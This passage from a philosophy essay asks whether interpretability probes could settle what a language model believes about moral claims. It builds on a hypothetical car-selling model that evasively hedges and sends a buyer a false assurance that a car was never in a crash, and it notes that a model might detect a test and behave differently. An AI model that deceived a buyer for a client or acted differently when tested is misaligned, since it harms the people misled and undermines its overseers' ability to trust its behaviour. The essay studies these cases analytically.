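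Interventions on the activations would give more direct evidence. Researchers could push the state for "Fish feel pain" towards truth while the model considers the claim about fishing. If the model is unsure about pain, the moral reading should rise. If its credence is split between theories, the reading should stay at 0.6, because the model was already certain that fish feel pain. Pushing the state towards falsehood would not distinguish these cases, because neither theory condemns catching fish that feel nothing, and the moral reading should fall in both.

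The model's choice of what to find out would also be informative, just as Ramsey's traveller showed his confidence by how far he would walk to ask the way. Suppose the model is advising a client about a trip. Doing something wrong would have a disutility of 10 for the client, and missing the trip a disutility of 3. If the model's credence that going is wrong is 0.6, going has an expected disutility of 6, so the model should advise against it. If its doubt is about pain, a study that settled the question would reduce the expected disutility from 3 to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, so reading it would be worth a disutility of up to 1.2. If its credence is split between moral theories, the study would be worth nothing, and the model should turn to moral philosophy instead. If it consulted an opinion poll and stopped there, that would suggest it was deferring to opinion or estimating it.

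A real model may combine several of these sources. If it has a credence of 0.75 that fish feel pain, and an independent credence of 0.8 in a theory on which their pain would make fishing for sport wrong, its credence that fishing for sport is wrong would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Evidence that raised its credence in fish pain to 0.95 would raise its moral credence only to 0.76, and most of the remaining doubt would be about the moral theory.

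## Whether finding the state would settle what the model believes

An internal state could pass these tests and still conflict with what the model says and does. Suppose a model is selling a used car for a client. The car was once in a serious crash, but the client tells the model to assure a buyer that it was not. When the model processes the sentence "Hiding the crash from the buyer is wrong", an internal state has a value of 0.9. The value is stable across wordings and personas, and it changes when the model reads a good argument. If researchers lower the value, the model becomes less critical of other sellers who hide crashes. But when a user asks whether hiding the crash is wrong, the model replies that thoughtful people disagree, and it then sends the buyer the false assurance.

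A credence of 0.9 that hiding the crash is wrong can be compatible with what the model says and does. The model could say "thoughtful people disagree" truthfully, if evasively, because that is a claim about people. It could also hide the crash because it cares more about obeying its client. If it gives wrongdoing a disutility of 2 and disobedience a disutility of 3, hiding the crash has an expected disutility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than 3, so it should obey. If it gave wrongdoing a disutility of 4, hiding the crash would have an expected disutility of 3.6, and it should refuse.

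### Representationalists and functionalists

Representationalists would probably say the model believes hiding the crash is wrong, because it has a state that represents this proposition, responds to arguments about it and influences related judgements. They could explain the hedging as a phrase the model learned in training, and the deception as something like weakness of will. A person can think eating meat is wrong and still order steak. But representationalists require the state to play the right role, and it is unclear how much of that role a state can fail to play and still be a belief.

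An agent may also have more than one representation of the same matter. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its written memory, because the agent plans from those sentences.

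Suppose the car-selling agent has written in its memory, "Hiding the crash is acceptable because the client asked for it." A representationalist could then count either this sentence or the activation as the agent's belief. The sentence is more likely to guide the sale, while the activation is more likely to guide the model's judgements of other sellers. The representationalist could also say that the agent has contradictory beliefs, since a system can store both a sentence and its negation.

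Functionalists would ask what the state typically does. Researchers could give the model 100 other jobs in which honesty is a slight disadvantage and no client has asked for deception. If the model is honest in 90 of them, and lowering the state makes it deceive in most of them, the state normally guides its conduct. The car sale is then an exception, which the client's instruction may explain. If lowering the state never changes the model's conduct, the state plays only part of the role of a belief. Functionalists who think that moral judgements need not motivate anyone could still count it as a belief.

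### Dispositionalists

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) contrasts "deep" accounts of belief with "superficial" ones. On a deep account, such as representationalism, a belief is whatever causes a certain pattern of behaviour, while on a superficial account it is the pattern itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls his own view "superficial" and has applied it to robots and language models. On this view, the value of 0.9 matters only through the dispositions it helps to produce.

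Other dispositionalists define belief and desire together. For Robert Stalnaker, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The deception is therefore hard to interpret until we know what the model wants. If it wants above all to avoid wrongdoing, it is not acting as if it believes hiding the crash is wrong. If it wants only to follow instructions, it would send the message whether or not it believed this.

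Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief they profess or that they lack it, and he calls such cases in-between believing. The car-selling model is further from belief than these people, because it doesn't profess that hiding the crash is wrong. But it has some of a believer's dispositions, such as criticizing other sellers. On Schwitzgebel's view, it is probably an in-between case, closer to not believing.

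Schwitzgebel also distinguishes dispositional belief from occurrent judgement, and a probe could find at most the judgement. The model might judge that hiding the crash is wrong whenever it considers the question and still not fully believe it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, makes a similar point about the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. Someone who endorses this claim doesn't fully believe it unless they also "walk the walk".

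In-between believing is different from having a credence of 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain has a definite attitude and consistently acts like a person who is unsure. An in-between believer may act as if she were certain in some situations and as if she had never considered the matter in others. Averaging her behaviour into a single number would hide this difference.

Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences. On this view, if language models have no conscious experiences, they can be borderline believers at most, even if they speak and act as a believer would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

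### Interpretationists

Donald Davidson's interpreter attributes beliefs using only behaviour, including speech. Daniel Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that interpretationism, the view Davidson and Dennett share, does not require any particular internal state. If two models behaved alike in every possible situation, Davidson and Dennett would attribute the same beliefs to both, even if only one had the state that reads 0.9.

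They would also look beyond a single sale, because one sale fits several interpretations. The model may think that hiding the crash is wrong but put its client first. It may be unsure whether hiding the crash is wrong, or it may have no opinion and be repeating a stock phrase. Suppose the client tells it to disclose the crash only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that hiding it is wrong. A model with a credence of 0.9 should disclose the crash, and one with a credence of 0.5 should not. A model with no opinion might do either, depending on the wording. Dennett would attribute whichever belief best predicted the model's behaviour across many such cases.

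Smolin and Wilder came closest to a test of this kind when they inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers. For the most capable models, that number correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80 to 95 percent of the time. An interpretationist should find this persuasive, at least for the factual questions Smolin and Wilder studied. But they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

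Lewis let his interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, so, as Chalmers points out, Lewis's approach is compatible with examining a system's internal mechanisms. In the car case, Lewis's Principle of Charity favours a high credence that hiding the crash is wrong, because most people who had read as much about fraud as the model has would think so. His Rationalization Principle requires beliefs and desires that make sense of the deception. A low credence would do that, but so would a high credence combined with a strong desire to obey. The reading of 0.9 favours the high credence. An interpreter like Lewis's would therefore treat the state as evidence for a belief, but would still attribute the belief on the basis of the whole interpretation.

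### When speech and action agree

If the model instead says hiding the crash is wrong and refuses to send the false assurance, defenders of the accounts would give nearly the same answer about whether it believes hiding the crash is wrong. The table shows their answers. The last column is for interpretationists who, like Davidson and Dennett, rely on behaviour.

| State | What the model says | What it does | Representationalist | Dispositionalist | Interpretationist |
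|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It is wrong | Refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | People disagree | Refuses | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| 0.9 | People disagree | Deceives | Probably | Mostly not | Depends on other cases |
| None | It is wrong | Refuses | No | Yes | Yes |

The agreement in the first row assumes that the model behaves the same way in many other situations. Even then, Schwitzgebel would call it a borderline case of belief if the model has no experiences.

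The first and last rows differ only in whether the model has the state, and only the representationalist judges them differently. A functionalist might accept that the model in the last row has the belief if several internal processes together play the role that a single state plays in the first. So when speech and action agree, finding the state would change few people's minds. It would matter more in the conflict case, but philosophers disagree about how much it should count there.

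### Acceptance and fragmented belief

Even a state that is consistent with everything the model says and does might not be a belief. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a May 2026 draft, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that probes cannot distinguish believing something from accepting it.

Suppose a caterer does not know whether a guest is allergic to nuts. She thinks it unlikely but plans the menu as if he were. She accepts that he is allergic without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) presents the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's version of this distinction between acceptance and belief. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, which people can do at will and for practical reasons. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics in this way when it is accurate enough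 for their purposes, though they know it is not strictly true.

Friedman and Duede use Michael Bratman's version of the distinction between belief and acceptance. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A caterer may accept that a guest has an allergy when planning a meal, but she would not report it if she were filling in a survey about allergies.

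Training could give a model something like acceptance. A developer might train a model to treat deception as wrong whenever it plans a task, and the model might use that premise without representing how likely it is to be true. This state could influence the model's output, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of the criteria for a belief-like state. Cohen's version of acceptance fits models less well than Bratman's, because a model does not choose its training.

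Friedman and Duede also argue that probes cannot distinguish a unified belief from a fragmented one. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that the information a person can use depends on what she is doing. For example, a man may be unable to recall his PIN when his wife asks for it, yet type it correctly at a cash machine. Likewise, the car-selling model may be able to use the judgement that hiding a crash is wrong when it evaluates other sellers, but not when it writes to a buyer.

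For these reasons, Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour in varied settings. They draw on an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish locate objects with a weak electric field, and neuroscientists first studied them by applying signals to the whole body. They did not realize that prey produces much more localized signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

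For a language model, the natural setting is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the user's requests, the tools available and the earlier text. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics and had them make related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about an issue, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

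Friedman and Duede note that we can describe this result without deciding whether the models had beliefs. They think we can also answer many practical questions about safety and trust without deciding this. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it sets aside the question of what the model believes.

### What behaviour leaves open

The same behaviour can also have different explanations. In a choice where only the expected disutility of wrongdoing matters, a model with a credence of 0.9 and a disutility of 2 will act like one with a credence of 0.45 and a disutility of 4. Researchers can tell the two models apart by making the decision depend on the probability alone, as the client's 80 percent rule does. But a model might notice the test and behave differently, a possibility that Friedman and Duede also raise.

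Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. They therefore expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to decide whether models have beliefs. Friedman and Duede reply that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Someone can know a model's activations perfectly without knowing what they mean. Researchers can read every activation in Othello-GPT, but whether they find a simple representation of the board depends on the concepts they look for. Neel Nanda and colleagues got very different results when they described each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Similarly, a researcher who knows every activation in the car-selling model could still mistake a state that represents "People call this wrong" for one that represents "This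 is wrong".

Friedman and Duede's objection is strongest against a probe used in only one setting. Using the same probe in many settings can help researchers draw the distinctions that concern Friedman and Duede. To test for acceptance, researchers could change what the model stands to gain from the deception without giving it new evidence. A credence of 0.9 should stay at 0.9 even if the model's choice changes, whereas acceptance may weaken. Behaviour alone could not separate these cases so easily, because higher stakes can change the choice in both.

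Researchers could test for fragmentation by reading the state when the model judges another seller and again when it writes to the buyer. Readings of 0.9 in both situations would suggest a single judgement that some other goal overrides. A reading of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second would suggest fragmentation, provided the probe works equally well in both.

Smolin and Wilder's method also offers a behavioural test for fragmentation. When they replaced the single degree of belief in their method with two numbers, the predictions did not noticeably improve, which is some evidence against fragmentation in their tasks. But each task was a single decision about a fact, and a model's moral opinions could still be fragmented between conversation and long jobs.

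Friedman and Duede are right that varied settings are essential, but researchers can study behaviour and internal states together. In the experiments where Gemma argued both sides of a debate, the probe's readings changed with the speaker. Researchers could not have discovered this from one setting or from the model's words alone.

### Whether models have attitudes at all

The dispute matters only if something in a language model represents things such as deception or crashes. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. One sceptical argument is that a model only predicts which token comes next, so it does not need to represent the world.

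Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Likewise, a model may predict text better by keeping track of what is true. But forming accurate beliefs brings no advantage in some environments, so Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

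Another argument is that words mean nothing to a system that has only encountered text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's activations, so the activations have a causal connection to cats. The connection can be indirect, just as a barometer's reading carries information about a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both. Many current models also process images, so an argument about text alone would not apply to them.

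Two results count against the further objection that models merely repeat what they have memorized. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and stopped relying on the memorized answers. Othello-GPT also handled positions from games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although researchers had left all such games out of its training.

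These replies are convincing for cats and board positions but less so for wrongness. Philosophers dispute whether moral facts cause anything, so it is unclear whether wrongness causes people to write about it in the way that cats cause people to write about cats. Knowing what people consider wrong helps a model predict text, but it is harder to see what the model would gain from also representing what is actually wrong.

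Chalmers observes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on how a system uses a state handle abstract concepts better, though they often leave the state's content partly undetermined. If this is right, a state could represent wrongness because of the inferences and choices it supports. The deception is then evidence both that the model does not believe hiding the crash is wrong and that the state may not represent wrongness.

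Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a text has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right about the text, the model states nothing when it writes that thoughtful people disagree, so its words cannot contradict anything. But the internal state could still have content. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who reads French aloud without understanding it. The sentences may mean nothing when he says them, but he still has beliefs.

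### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers proposes to avoid much of this dispute by using generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. Researchers could say that the car-selling model has a generalized credence of 0.9 that hiding the crash is wrong, without deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers separates this project from "mentalistic interpretability", the attempt to find out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires.

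The proposal openly changes the question, and for good reason. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will deceive the next buyer does not need to know whether it has a mind. But even with generalized attitudes, the engineer in the conflict case still has to decide whether the state is a generalized credence, a generalized acceptance or a record of what people think. The state does something different in each case, which leads to different predictions.

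Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs" can also differ from his generalized attitudes. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* points out that he defines a quasi-belief exactly as an interpretationist defines a belief, except that he is introducing a new term, not giving a theory of what belief is. The essay says that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important. If the car-selling model usually hides crashes and hedges about them, it may have no quasi-belief that hiding them is wrong, even though it has a generalized credence of 0.9.

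Chalmers thinks the word "belief" covers several notions, so some disputes about who has beliefs are partly verbal. We could use "belief₁" for a state that represents a claim and supports inferences from it, and "belief₂" for a general pattern of speech and action. The model in the conflict case has the belief₁ that hiding the crash is wrong but mostly lacks the belief₂. A representationalist and a dispositionalist could agree on all of this and still disagree about which one should be called a belief.

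A buyer deciding whether to trust the model should care about belief₂, while a researcher who wants to know what the model might do under other instructions should also care about belief₁. But the dispute is partly about facts. If the model has no state with moral content, it lacks belief₁ on anyone's definition. Whether it has conscious experiences is a separate question that we cannot settle by defining new terms.

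### Evidence that falls short of settling the question

A finding settles what a model believes if no further fact about the model could change the answer. Evidence only makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose we begin with a credence of 0.3 that the model believes hiding the crash is wrong. We think that researchers would find the state with a probability of 0.8 if the model has this belief, and 0.1 if it does not. When they find it, our credence should rise to

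(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77.

We then learn that the model deceived the buyer. Suppose that, whether or not researchers had found the state, a model with the belief would do this 20 percent of the time and a model without it 70 percent of the time. Our credence then falls to about 0.49, which is still higher than the 0.3 we began with. The discovery was strong evidence, but it did not settle the question, because a single fact about the model's behaviour could cancel much of its effect.

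Finding the state would come closest to settling the question for a representationalist, but only if researchers had also established what the state represents and that it plays enough of the role of a belief. For a dispositionalist, the state is evidence about unobserved behaviour, such as what the model would do without the client's instruction. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis could also use it to predict behaviour, and Lewis could use it to choose between interpretations that explain the behaviour equally well.

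This calculation assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer. If Schwitzgebel is right about in-between cases, we could know every disposition the model has and still find neither answer quite right.

### What the state could show about hedging

Even if the state is not a belief, researchers could learn how much the model's hedging reveals about it. They could read the state for 50 moral claims and compare the readings with the model's answers. Suppose the readings range from 0.05 to 0.95, but the model says that thoughtful people disagree about 45 of the claims. Its hedging then carries little information about the state. If another model hedged only when the reading was between 0.3 and 0.7, its hedging would carry much more.

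An intervention would show whether the state affects the wording. If researchers move the value for one claim from 0.5 to 0.95 and the model stops hedging, the wording depends on the state. If the model gives the same answer at every value, it has probably learned the wording as a response to the topic. The second result would matter to a developer that wanted its model's expressions of moral uncertainty to be calibrated.

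What the mismatch means would still depend on what the state is. If it is a credence, the model is concealing an opinion when it hedges about hiding the crash. If it is a record of popular opinion, the model represents nearly everyone as condemning this kind of deception, so its answer exaggerates how much people disagree. If it is a form of acceptance, the model hedges about a premise it uses in its reasoning.

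A mismatch alone would not show that the model is lying. As Smolin and Wilder note, deceiving someone requires knowingly misleading them, so the model can be dishonest only if it has beliefs. Researchers could still warn users that the model's hedging is a poor guide to how it will judge a seller who hides a crash.
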